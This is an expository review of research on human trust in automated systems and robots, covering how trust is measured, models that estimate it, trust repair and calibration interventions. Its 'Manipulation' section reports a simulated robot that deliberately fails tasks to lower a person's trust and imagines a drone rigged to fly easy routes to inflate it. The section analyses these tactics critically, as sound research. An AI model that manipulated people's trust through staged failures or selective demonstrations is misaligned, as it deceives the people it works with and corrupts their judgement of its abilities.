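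Adding up the ratings for twelve statements may smooth out some of the unevenness, but it also assumes that a point of wariness cancels a point of confidence, and it gives familiarity the same weight as reliability. In the Army data, "I am familiar with the system" fitted the other statements worst, which makes sense because an operator can be very familiar with a drone that performs poorly.

Averages are safest when the difference is large and nearly everyone's ratings move in the same direction. If a study reports that average trust rose from 4.8 to 5.0, it helps to know how many people gave higher ratings and how many gave lower ones, because that comparison doesn't assume that the steps on the rating scale are equal.

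### Behaviour

Researchers who observe behaviour can record every decision without interrupting anyone. They count how often people follow a system's advice, leave it in control, take over from it, check its work or hand it a task. Kohn and colleagues distinguish compliance, which means actively following a recommendation or responding to an alarm, from reliance in a narrow sense, which means leaving the automation alone while no alarm sounds.

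Each behaviour has a standard interpretation and at least one rival:

| What the operator does | Standard interpretation | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the drone in control | She trusts it | She is too busy to take over |
| Takes over | She distrusts it | She wants to practise |
| Checks its camera feed | She distrusts it | She has nothing else to do |
| Accepts its advice quickly | She trusts it | She had already reached the same decision |
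| Reacts slowly to an alarm | She had trusted it too much to stay alert | She is tired |
| Hands it a task she could do herself | She trusts it | She thinks even less of her own flying |

Evidence supports some of these rival explanations. Kohn and colleagues cite studies in which busy people relied on automation because they had no attention to spare, and in which people relied more on themselves when the risk was high. In other work, people with too little to do made a habit of checking. The two timing measures are easy to confuse, because researchers treat a slow decision about advice as a sign of distrust but a slow reaction to an alarm as a sign of trust. The evidence on reaction times is mixed, and some researchers advise using them cautiously.

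Agreement alone is also a poor measure of trust. Suppose a drone recommends a route on each of 100 flights, and the operator would have chosen the same route on 80 of them anyway. If she follows those 80 recommendations and 10 of the other 20, her agreement rate is 90%, but she changed her mind on only half of the flights where the recommendation differed from her own choice. Some researchers therefore have people choose before they see the recommendation, then measure how often they switch when it differs from their choice.

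Researchers often summarise behaviour as a rate over a block of time, so an operator who accepts four out of five recommendations gets a "trust rate" of 0.8. This rate does not show the order of her decisions. If she rejected only the first recommendation, she may be growing more confident in the system, but if she rejected only the last, something may have just gone wrong.

Some experiments borrow a game from economics, in which a participant can send money to a partner knowing that the amount may triple. Researchers have had people play it after working with an automated partner, and treat the amount sent as a measure of trust. Participants do risk something, but only money, and an operator might trust her drone near a live conductor without thinking it a good investment partner.

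### Gaze, skin and brain

Eye trackers record where a person looks and for how long. Researchers mark the part of the screen or room where the automation is working, then calculate how often the person looks at it or for what share of the time. In a study by Hergeth and colleagues, people who trusted the automation less monitored it more. For the drone, researchers might measure how much of the flight an operator spends looking at its position on her tablet.

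Measuring trust by how much an operator watches a drone works best if she has something else to look at. If her only job is to watch the drone, she will watch it steadily whether or not she trusts it. Glances are also informative only when trust matters, so researchers have to choose those moments in advance. Studies that tried to infer trust from the pattern of eye movements, rather than from how much people monitored the automation, got inconsistent results.

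Sweat is harder to interpret. Electrodes on the hand measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweat. Kohn and colleagues cite work in which skin conductance changed with trust, but it also increases with stress, mental effort and pleasure. An operator may sweat because she doubts the drone, because it is near a live conductor, or because it has just found the cracked insulator she was looking for.

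Heart rate has the same problem. Waytz and colleagues expected that people who trusted a self-driving car would have a smaller rise in heart rate during an accident, and successfully used this as one part of a combined measure. Variation in the time between heartbeats is a less obvious measure of stress, and attempts to use it to measure trust in automation have had little success.

Brain measures could in principle measure trust more directly. Electrodes on the scalp pick up signals of surprise when automation makes an error, and brain scans have shown differences between trust in people and trust in machines. But surprise isn't a sign of distrust, since an operator who trusts her drone completely should be more surprised when it fails than one who expected it to fail. Researchers can interpret the signal only if they know something about what the operator expected, and the simplest way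 to find out is to ask her.

### From stated trust to reliance

In two recent studies by McGrath and colleagues, each with 270 people, participants read a short story about an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps choose a phone plan. They then filled in the Jian checklist and said whether they would follow the system's recommendation. Some stories described a system that performed well or acted with integrity, and others described a poor one. Average trust was 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the good systems than for the poor ones, which is a very large difference.

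In the integrity study, participants' background, their general tendency to trust people and machines, and the version of the story explained between 30% and 55% of the variance in their intentions. Adding trust scores raised this to over 70% for every application, and the figure also exceeded 70% in the performance study. A general tendency to trust other people mostly did not predict trust in the systems, but a tendency to trust machines often did.

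However, these figures measure intentions, and the participants never used any of the systems. They rated their trust and their intentions in the same sitting, in response to similarly worded questions, and their answers had no consequences for them. Someone who has just agreed she can trust an assistant will probably say she would follow its advice, if only to be consistent. McGrath and colleagues recognise the limits of measuring intentions and call for studies of actual behaviour.

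People's stated trust does not always match their behaviour. Kohn and colleagues describe a study by Wiegmann and colleagues that measured both. Each changed with the automation's reliability, and the two were correlated, but they did not match closely. Lee and Moray found in 1992 that reliance does not always change when trust does. They later proposed that people hand over control when their trust in the automation exceeds their confidence in themselves. By this account, an expert pilot who rates her trust in a drone at 6 out of 7 and her confidence in herself at 7 would fly by hand, while a novice who rates them at 4 and 3 would delegate, even though he trusts the drone less.

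If people delegate when their trust in a system exceeds their self-confidence, a trust questionnaire can't predict reliance very well even if it measures trust perfectly. Suppose trust and self-confidence have the same average, vary equally from person to person, and are unrelated. Trust alone then explains half the variance in the difference between them. If both are also normally distributed, trust explains only about a third of the variance in the yes-or-no decision to delegate. A study that found this much would be good evidence for the questionnaire, even though the figure looks low beside 70%.

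Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing behavioural measures with questionnaires, so that researchers can distinguish trust from other causes of behaviour, such as workload. If a company already asks its operators twelve questions about a drone, it would probably learn more about when they will use the drone by adding one question about their own flying than by adding nine more about the drone.

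## How trust changes with experience, and models that estimate it

An operator may answer a trust questionnaire quite differently after the drone crashes. In 2015 Hoff and Bashir separated the parts of trust that change quickly from those that hardly change. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the circumstances and on the operator's own state, so it may drop when she is tired or when the drone's route crosses a motorway. Learned trust comes from what she knows about the particular system. She has some of it before the first flight, from her training or a salesman's talk, and the rest changes with each flight she watches.

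### Which factors matter most

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled the research on people and robots to find out what influences trust most. They collected 29 empirical reports from 1996 to 2010, of which 10 contained usable correlations and 11 usable experimental effects. They distinguished factors in the robot, the person and the environment. Within the robot, they separated performance, such as reliability and false alarms, from attributes, such as personality and resemblance to a human. The experimental effects below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large:

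| Factor | Correlation with trust (studies) | Experimental effect (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, overall | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| Person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

Performance has the highest figure in both columns, which is reassuring, since people ought to trust a machine for what it can do. But a correlation of 0.34 means that performance accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust, and the experimental figure comes from just two studies. The figure for attributes is less reassuring, since it suggests that changing only a machine's appearance or manner can raise trust by nearly half a standard deviation.

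The last row is the easiest to misread. *When To Seek Help* (2024), a paper on robots that ask people for assistance, repeats a ranking in which human factors such as expertise and personality have the least influence on trust. Hancock and colleagues had too little data to support much of a ranking. Their experimental average for human factors, −0.02, combines effects of +0.01 and −0.88. That average is possible only if the second study gets about 3% of the weight, so either that study was tiny or one of the numbers is a misprint. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding from so few studies that human characteristics are unimportant. The updated meta-analysis, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), found significant influences in all three categories, including the human one.

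Nearly all the studies in the 2011 analysis measured trust once, after an interaction. They can suggest that people come to trust a more reliable robot more, but they can't show how long a person takes to notice that a robot has become less reliable.

### Losing trust and regaining it

In 1992, Lee and Moray studied how trust changes with experience, using a simulated pasteurisation plant in which volunteers could control the pumps by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Trust fell after faults and recovered slowly once the faults stopped. Lee and Moray modelled trust as a time series in which trust at each moment depends on trust a moment earlier, how well the plant is performing and whether a fault has occurred.

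A simplified version with invented weights shows why trust recovers slowly. Suppose an operator's new trust is 80% of her old trust plus 20% of her latest experience, which counts as 1 for a good flight and 0 for a failure. If her trust is 0.9 and the drone fails, it drops to 0.72. The next two good flights raise it to 0.78 and then 0.82, and she needs five in a row to get back above 0.9.

Volunteers at the plant also considered their confidence in themselves when deciding whether to take control. If a fault leaves an operator more confident in her own flying than in the drone's, her trust in it may never recover, because she won't see it fly well if she stops using it. Something like this happened to SWORD, an armed ground robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. According to Hancock and colleagues, it was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions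 had caused it to move unexpectedly.

Recovery can also be quick. In two driving-simulator experiments, people rode in a car that steered and overtook by itself on a motorway, and repeatedly rated their trust on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, with 31 participants, about half experienced a malfunction midway. The car warned them, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, then returned to 5.7 after the next stretch of normal driving. A few overtakings later it had reached 6.0, compared with 5.7 for people who had experienced no malfunction, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

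This malfunction was very mild. The car handled it safely, nobody was harmed, and every participant had already experienced one such stop in a practice drive. A drone hitting a conductor would be a harsher test. Even in the simulator, trust didn't always recover. When the car reached the limit of what it could handle, it asked the driver to take over. Trust dipped and recovered after the first request, but after a second one near the end, it fell in both groups and was still falling at the final rating.

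In the second experiment, which had 47 participants, some learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces could confuse the car's sensors, and practised the emergency stop. Their trust barely changed when the malfunction occurred (5.75 to 5.67), while uninformed participants' trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 before recovering. The warning did not noticeably lower initial trust either, which is useful for companies worried about putting off customers. But the two groups that experienced the malfunction had only 11 and 12 people, and the informed group received both an explanation and a rehearsal, so either could have made the difference.

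### Trust as a running count

If trust follows a system's record, a computer with access to that record should be able to estimate a person's trust without constantly asking them. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) presents such a model, based on three earlier findings: present trust depends on past trust, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes with experience.

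The model represents trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. One can think of α as the weight of good experiences and β as the weight of bad ones. Each success adds an amount w_s to α, and each failure adds an amount w_f to β. The estimate of trust is the mean of the distribution:

estimated trust = α / (α + β)

Suppose an operator starts with α = 1 and β = 1, so her estimated trust is 0.5, and then watches 18 successful flights and 2 failures. If each flight counts once, α becomes 19 and β becomes 3, and her estimated trust is 19/22, or 0.86. If each failure counts three times, β becomes 7 and her estimated trust is 19/26, or 0.73.

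More flights will not bring the second figure up to the drone's true success rate. If the drone succeeds on a share r of its flights, the estimate settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

If a drone succeeds 90% of the time and its operator counts each failure three times, her trust settles at 0.75, however many flights she watches. Her trust is stable, responds to evidence and depends on the drone's real performance, but it remains too low. When delegating a flight is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 0.8, she would never send the drone, even though she should always send it.

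A person can lose more trust from a failure than she gains from a success without giving failures extra weight. For the operator at 19/22 who counts every success and failure once, another success would raise her trust to 20/23, a gain of 0.006, while a failure would lower it to 19/23, a loss of 0.038. The failure has about six times the effect only because it is more surprising. To find out whether someone gives failures extra weight, researchers have to estimate how much weight she gives to successes and failures, as Guo and Yang did.

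The data came from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. Participants flew the drones with a joystick while looking for threats in their camera images. An automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable helped them, and they reported their trust after every trial. For each person, the model began with starting values and weights typical of the other 38, then adjusted them using that person's reports from the first ten trials and every tenth trial afterwards. For most people, failures carried more weight than successes.

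On a scale from 0 to 1, Guo and Yang's model had a typical error (root mean square error) of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's older time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo, another older model. OPTIMo normally also uses people's behaviour, but Guo and Yang removed those inputs to compare the three models on equal terms, so the result doesn't show how well OPTIMo works as designed. They also did not test the simple method of repeating a person's last report until the next one arrives, which might have done rather well because most people's trust settled down after the early trials. Their model's error grew from 0.059 with a report every second trial to 0.085 with one every 25, so the model reduces the need to ask people about their trust but doesn't remove it.

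The model didn't fit the people Guo and Yang call "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, or "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. It also assumes that a system's ability never changes. If a drone has succeeded on 180 of 200 flights and a software update then makes it fail half the time, 20 more flights only lower the estimate from 0.90 to 0.86. An operator who had watched those ten failures would probably have lost more trust than that.

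Other researchers have changed what counts as an experience. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates the estimate at every step of a task rather than only at the end. This suits a long inspection flight, where a lurch near a conductor can lower the operator's trust even if the drone lands safely. In *ToP-ToM* (2023), which simulates a card game, the amounts added to α and β depend on what the players and the robot each do.

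### Trust as a hidden state

A running count depends on the system's record, but an operator's actions are also evidence of her trust. Xu and Dudek's *OPTIMo* (2015) treats trust as a hidden variable and infers it separately for each person, from both the system's record and the person's actions.

The model infers an operator's trust from her behavior using Bayes' rule. Suppose she is equally likely to have high or low trust. In gusts, operators with high trust take over from the drone 10% of the time, and those with low trust 60% of the time. If she takes over, the probability that her trust is low rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. If she leaves the drone alone, it falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 31%. The calculation for the next gust starts from this new probability, adjusted for how the drone has just performed. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed percentages.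 If she took over because she wanted the practice, the model will wrongly count that as evidence of low trust.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, went further by having a robot use such an estimate to plan its actions. They used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method of planning when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is trust, which has seven possible levels. The software assigns a probability to each level and updates the probabilities after each observation. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, including the action's effect on later steps.

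In their task, a robot arm and a person clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick the object up herself. The team scores as follows:

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the earlier rule for delegation, a person should let the robot take the glass only if she thinks its chance of success is above 0.75, but she risks nothing by letting it take a bottle. Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people online to estimate how trust changes after each outcome and how often people with a given level of trust step in. With these estimates, the robot's best plan was to start with the bottles, which people let it take even if they distrusted it, and take the glass last. A robot that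 didn't account for trust started with the glass because it was worth the most.

Chen and colleagues tested both robots with 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real arm. The arm always succeeded, so every intervention was unnecessary. Online, people with the trust-aware robot intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass, and teams scored significantly higher. In the laboratory, nobody with the trust-aware robot intervened for the can, and interventions for the glass were 71% less frequent, though each group had only ten people.

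These results are good evidence that the order of tasks matters, but much weaker evidence that the robot needs to estimate trust. A robot that always started with the cheapest objects might have done as well, but neither experiment included one. Including trust also improves predictions of people's choices only slightly. The model that included it had a log-likelihood of −153.37 (closer to zero is better), compared with −156.40 for a model that ignored it. The trust model also has at least three more adjustable parameters. The Akaike criterion, a common rule of thumb, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter, which leaves the two models roughly tied.

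### Estimating trust for a new operator

Fitting a trust model to one person takes a lot of data from that person, but a model of the average person may not describe anyone very well. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) sorts people into a few types as a compromise. In the study, 51 people supervised a simulated formation of robots that searched for 30 survivors. Each supervisor chose how widely the robots spread out, did subtraction problems as a secondary task, and reported changes in trust in steps of five percentage points.

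One model of trust in robots that search for survivors calculates the next level of trust by adding a multiple of the current level, a multiple of recent performance and a constant. Performance is how fast the robots have lately found survivors compared with their average so far. The model uses one set of numbers when performance is better than average and another when it is worse, so it can describe people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, or the reverse.

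Williams and colleagues classed about 59% of participants as ambivalent, 33% as pessimistic, with trust that fell quickly and rose slowly, and 8% as optimistic, with the opposite pattern. In a second session with the same people, models fitted to each group had smaller worst errors than a single model fitted to everyone. For the pessimists and optimists, the group models' worst errors were also smaller than those of models fitted to each individual, probably because the individual models were fitted to quirks of the first session that didn't recur.

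The approach is sensible, since a drone company could place a new operator in a group after a few flights, without collecting months of data. But the optimistic group appears to consist of four people, and because everyone in the second session had also been in the first, the test doesn't show how well the method would classify someone new. In the pessimists' equation, the multiplier for performance is also negative, which would mean they trust the robots slightly less when the robots do better. It seems more likely that their trust drifted for reasons the model doesn't include.

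All these models estimate what a person thinks of a system. Judging whether she trusts it too much also requires an estimate of how much trust the system deserves. *CRIDIT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot that computes both while someone uses it for hiring, financial or legal work. It estimates the user's trust mostly from whether she accepts its answers, and less from her own ratings. It estimates its own trustworthiness from a general benchmark score and from events that an observer marks as good or bad. If the first estimate exceeds the second by more than a set margin, the software reports overtrust.

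Over 15 sessions and 144 recorded steps, the loop ran as intended but exposed two design faults. The benchmark score was a poor starting point because it had little to do with the user's task, and the margins meant to make the software react sooner when the stakes were high did not do so. Ding and colleagues trace both faults to comparing two single numbers, and recommend comparing the evidence behind them instead. The earlier example of calm air and gusts supports their point, because software that compared only the overall figures would report no gap even when a well-calibrated operator flew her drone into a gale.

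### Repairing trust after a failure

Trust repair is the restoration of trust after a failure. Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot that detects a sudden drop in its owner's trust could use repair strategies to regain it. Ding and colleagues draw on work by de Visser and colleagues that treats explanation and correction as the main repair strategies. An explanation affects what the operator concludes from the failure, while a correction fixes what the system did.

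The running count helps to show when an explanation should preserve trust. Suppose the drone crashes after the operator has counted 19 good experiences and 3 bad ones. Normally her trust would fall from 0.86 to 0.83. If the company shows her that a faulty batch of propellers caused the crash, and that it has replaced them all, she has good reason to leave the failure out of her count. If the drone then crashes again in the same way, she should count both failures, which lowers her trust to 0.79. She should also be slower to believe the next explanation. By this reasoning, explanations become less effective as failures repeat, unless each one identifies a problem that the company has really fixed.

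An apology on its own gives her no reason to change the count, because a manufacturer that apologises may still be using the same propellers. If the manufacturer also promises to replace them, that promise gives her a reason. A denial, such as blaming the crash on freak weather, is a kind of explanation, and she can test it against later flights in the same way.

In the chatbot sessions, corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases where they occurred, although the designers had programmed the chatbot to respond to overtrust with explanations. Ding and colleagues conclude that designers can't simply reuse the standard trust-repair actions. Six cases without a comparison group are weak evidence, but the result makes sense, because correcting the system's output can narrow the gap even if the user doesn't change her mind.

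### Manipulation

A system that can predict how its actions affect a person's trust can also choose actions to change that trust. Chen and colleagues showed this in a simulation where they gave their robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass, let it fail on purpose, and reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The best plan was now to reach for the can first and see what the person did. If she stepped in, her trust was already low enough that she would probably take over when the robot reached for the glass. If she let the robot continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles to lower her trust before it reached for the glass.

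Deliberately failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, while leaving the glass to the robot loses 7.8 points on average. Failing on purpose is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance that she rescues the glass by about 12 percentage points. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that tried to maximise trust. Chen and colleagues tested deliberate failure only on their model of people, not with human participants.

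The objection is that the same software would serve worse aims equally well. A manufacturer paid by the flight could set the reward so that a drone flies its easiest routes while a new customer is watching. After 20 successes in calm air, the customer's count gives a trust of 21/22, or 0.95, and she sends the drone into gusts, where it completes 55% of its flights. The successes she saw were real, but the selection of easy routes misled her.

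Chen and colleagues' robot offers a partial safeguard because it maximises the team's score rather than trust, and lowers the person's trust when it is too high. The safeguard works if the score reflects what the person wants. But someone has to write the score, and Chen and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. A customer cannot tell from a drone's behaviour whether the manufacturer wrote its score for her benefit or for the company's.

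Starting with the bottles is defensible, since the robot really could pick them up and the person was right to trust it more afterwards. People build trust the same way. A new colleague starts with simple jobs and moves on to harder ones as others gain confidence in him, and nobody calls it manipulation. Failing on purpose is harder to defend because it gives the person false evidence. A colleague who dropped bottles so that nobody would hand him a wine glass would be misleading people, when he could simply have said that he was bad with glasses. Chen and colleagues considered failure as a signal because their arm could not speak. A drone with a tablet display can show its limits on the screen, so it doesn't have that reason to fail on purpose.

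False evidence also does harm beyond the current task. After watching the robot drop three bottles, a person may start picking up bottles herself, even though the robot is good at it. The model can't represent this loss because it treats trust in the whole robot as one number, a limitation Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

A useful test is whether a tactic would still work on someone who knew about it. Telling people that the robot starts with easy objects would weaken the effect a little, since they would wait to see how it managed the harder ones. If they also knew that it sometimes fails on purpose, the effect would be lost, because they could no longer learn anything from its failures. Chen and colleagues assume in their model that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, but a robot that followed the plan for long enough would give people good reason to expect deception.

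## Experiments that try to correct too much or too little trust

A company whose operators trust a drone too much has more honest options than making it fail on purpose. It can brief them on the drone's limits, let them practise, or have the software display how sure it is. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers that tested such interventions, and sorted the interventions along four lines:

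| Distinction | For the drone |
|---|---|
| Outside use or during use ("exo" or "endo") | A briefing before the flight, or a warning during it |
| Warranted or unwarranted | A true flight record, or a friendly voice |
| Static or adaptive | The same message for everyone, or one that appears only when an operator relies too much or too little |
| Performance or process | How often the drone completes its flights, or how it judges the wind |

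They left out studies that only tried to raise trust, because nobody can tell whether more trust is an improvement without knowing what the system can do.

Even so, most of the researchers used a weak test: they counted trust as calibrated if people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Suppose one drone completes 90% of its flights and another completes 50%. Operators who estimate 95% and 85% would pass this test, although they badly overtrust the worse drone. Only 18 papers compared people's reliance with an ideal amount. None of the studies took place in the field, and few recruited experts.

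### Information and training

The simplest intervention is to tell people what a machine can and can't do, on the assumption that they misjudge it because they don't know. In one study from the survey, Khastgir and colleagues told people about the capabilities and limits of automated vehicles. Trust rose for both a more capable vehicle and a less capable one, and accidents with the less capable one fell. Accidents may have fallen despite this apparent step towards overtrust because people trusted the vehicle more where it worked and watched it more closely where it didn't, though a single trust rating can't show whether they did.

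A briefing doesn't help everyone equally. Kraus and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard made more use of information about reliability. Practice also seems to help, since Johnson and colleagues found that a training phase made people's trust better calibrated. Leichtmann and colleagues found that lessons on how a system works helped less than adding explanations.

False information about a system's reliability may do limited damage. When Rechkemmer and colleagues gave people wrong reliability figures, people soon disregarded the figures and relied on what they observed. But this depends on seeing results quickly. A drone operator knows within the hour whether the drone came back, but may not learn for months that it missed a cracked insulator.

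People may also want to know a system's priorities. The In the Moment programme, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, set out to test whether people delegate more readily to software that shares their priorities. The programme concerns decisions such as battlefield triage, where experts disagree about the right answer. Shared priorities are sensible to look for in such cases, but they justify only part of the trust that delegation needs. A medic who agrees with the software about whom to treat first still has to know whether it can recognise internal bleeding.

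### Learning from mistakes

People often give a system's mistakes too much or too little weight. Feedback on its performance therefore may not correct their trust in either direction, even when they see every success and failure and could count them.

In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automatic detector. They trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Learning why it might make mistakes restored their trust, but also made them rely on it more when that wasn't warranted, so the explanation raised trust without making it more accurate.

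Robinette and colleagues found almost the opposite in a staged emergency in 2016. A robot guided 26 volunteers to a meeting room, navigating badly for half of them. Smoke then filled the corridor, a fire alarm sounded, and the robot pointed towards an exit the volunteers had not used. All 26 followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in. In small follow-up tests, some people obeyed the robot even when it directed them to a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway.

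Some of this obedience was reasonable. The volunteers could assume that an emergency robot belonged to the building's safety equipment, and that a university would not let an experiment hurt them. Walking towards the dark room is much harder to defend. The students with the photographs could rely on their own eyesight instead, whereas someone in a smoky corridor has a few seconds and may not feel confident of any route. This difference might explain why mistakes destroyed reliance in the photograph experiment but hardly affected it in the robot experiment.

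*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of trust in AI advice. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced errors and then measured reliance. People's reported trust fell modestly, and their reliance fell less. Fike and colleagues describe this as overreliance that persisted despite the errors. But reliance need not fall as far as trust. An operator who completes 80% of flights when she flies them herself should still send the autonomous drone if her estimate of its chance of success falls from 95% to 85%.

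The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from F-16 pilots, whose Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and returns control to the pilot. Researchers who followed US Air Force pilots after the system entered service found that trust grew with documented rescues. Most pilots never experience a rescue themselves, so their trust came largely from other pilots' rescues. That trust was still warranted, because a worse system would have produced fewer rescues to hear about. However, the studies had no comparison group, and pilots can't learn from a record of rescues how often the system will take over when it shouldn't.

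### Displaying uncertainty

An uncertainty display is meant to help people decide case by case whether to rely on a system. If a drone does well in calm air and badly in gusts, the operator's tablet should show the chance of success in the current wind, because an operator who sees only an average over both conditions can't judge when to take over.

Experiments with displays of a system's confidence or reliability have had mixed results. Wischnewski and colleagues report that displaying an AI's confidence improved trust calibration in a study by Zhang and colleagues, but that displaying the probabilities of its possible answers did not in a study by Ribeiro and colleagues. McGuirl and Sarter found that reliability figures worked better if the system kept them up to date. In some studies the displays added to people's workload, and in one, unreliable cues led to overtrust.

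Language models often sound certain when they are wrong, but their answers can be worded to express uncertainty. Mark Steyvers and colleagues at UC Irvine (2025) found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of the models' answers, and that phrases expressing uncertainty helped them judge it better. In *Layers of Uncertainty*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2025) had 240 people predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. Trust was lower when the display indicated high uncertainty, and higher when it indicated low uncertainty, than when people saw only the AI's prediction.

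Trust should respond this way to a good display, but it would respond the same way to a display of made-up numbers. Uncertainty from randomness in the outcome affected trust more than uncertainty from gaps in the AI's knowledge. An operator would want to know which type she was facing, since more training data might help a drone that has rarely seen ceramic insulators but won't make gusts predictable.

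Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, tested displays in people's work. They gave 51 gig drivers in four American cities a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. One group saw a single weekly estimate, a second saw a daily one, a third saw a range from a bad week to a good one, and a fourth saw the range with more cautious wording, which described what a driver would earn "on average". All four groups also saw hourly estimates. The drivers used the tool on seven days within a fortnight.

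Giving estimates as ranges raised drivers' trust in the tool, although the researchers had expected ranges to lower it by drawing attention to how wrong the tool could be. One likely reason is that a driver who earns $700 will see an estimate of "$800" as wrong, but not one of "$600 to $1,000". Daily estimates and cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low.

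These comparisons are fragile because each group had only about 13 drivers. Eighteen of the 51 drivers left before the end, and those who disliked the tool probably left first, which would make average trust appear to grow. The researchers also counted drivers who missed the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool, though they may just have been busy. The tool's earnings estimates were reasonable, since drivers reported earning more than predicted on 23% of days and less on 28%. But more reliance is an improvement only if the recommended hours paid better than the ones drivers would have chosen themselves.

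Designers can also hide doubtful material. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI answers and varied how they presented the claims that a check had rated as less factual. Removing those claims or making them vague led people to trust the answers more than highlighting them did, and people thought the answers were just as good. If the check is accurate, the shortened answers deserve the extra trust. If it sometimes removes true claims, readers can't notice the error because they never see those claims. For example, if a drone's software deleted every doubtful crack from its inspection report, the operator could trust the report and miss a crack that later broke an insulator.

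### Explanations

Researchers have also tried to calibrate trust by explaining a system's reasoning, assuming that people who see the reasoning can tell whether it suits the case. The results are even less consistent than those for confidence displays. The survey by Wischnewski and colleagues describes one study of image classification in which visual explanations helped. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations of individual predictions had no effect on calibration, and Wang and colleagues found that explanations helped only when the system was unreliable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw more of a model's inner workings were worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, and suggested that these people had too much information to take in.

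Some of this makes sense if people weigh the effort of studying an explanation against its benefit. They won't study an explanation that is more demanding than the task itself, so an explanation is most useful when checking it takes less effort than working out the answer. If the suspected crack is circled on a photograph, the operator only has to look inside the circle. Checking a table of the forty image features that contributed to the verdict would take her at least as much effort as looking for the crack herself, and she may take the table's mere presence as a sign of quality.

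### Making people think first

Many people accept advice without examining it, however well a designer presents it. Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt this habit. *Engaging with AI* (2025) describes the theory that they disrupt intuitive thinking at the moment of decision and prompt slower, more analytical thinking. An interface might make the operator record her own decision before it displays the drone's, delay the advice, or leave her to work out the conclusion.

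Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions of this broad kind in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each first answer they read advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was wrong about as often as it was right. One group received plain advice, and each of the others received one of these versions:

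- a disclaimer at the end, which reminded people to verify the information
- red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability
- an argument that supported an answer without stating it

On the logic questions, people whose first answer differed from the advice behaved as follows:

| Version of the advice | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
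|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice. But highlighting reduced reliance on correct advice almost as much, so it made people less willing to follow advice in general and barely more selective about which advice they followed.

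Whether reluctance to follow advice helps depends on how good the advice is. If the advice were right half the time, people who behaved as in the table would make the right choice about whether to follow it 55% of the time with plain advice and 57% with highlighting. If the advice were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, the figures would be 64% and 53%. An intervention that slightly helps users of a poor model could therefore harm users of a good one.

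The disclaimer did best and was the only version that Bo and colleagues found to make reliance significantly more appropriate. They measured this by dividing the first column of percentages by the second. This ratio has its own bias, because it rises when people become more reluctant to follow any advice. Subtracting 20 percentage points from both figures for plain advice raises the ratio from 1.18 to 1.28, although people are no better at telling good advice from bad.

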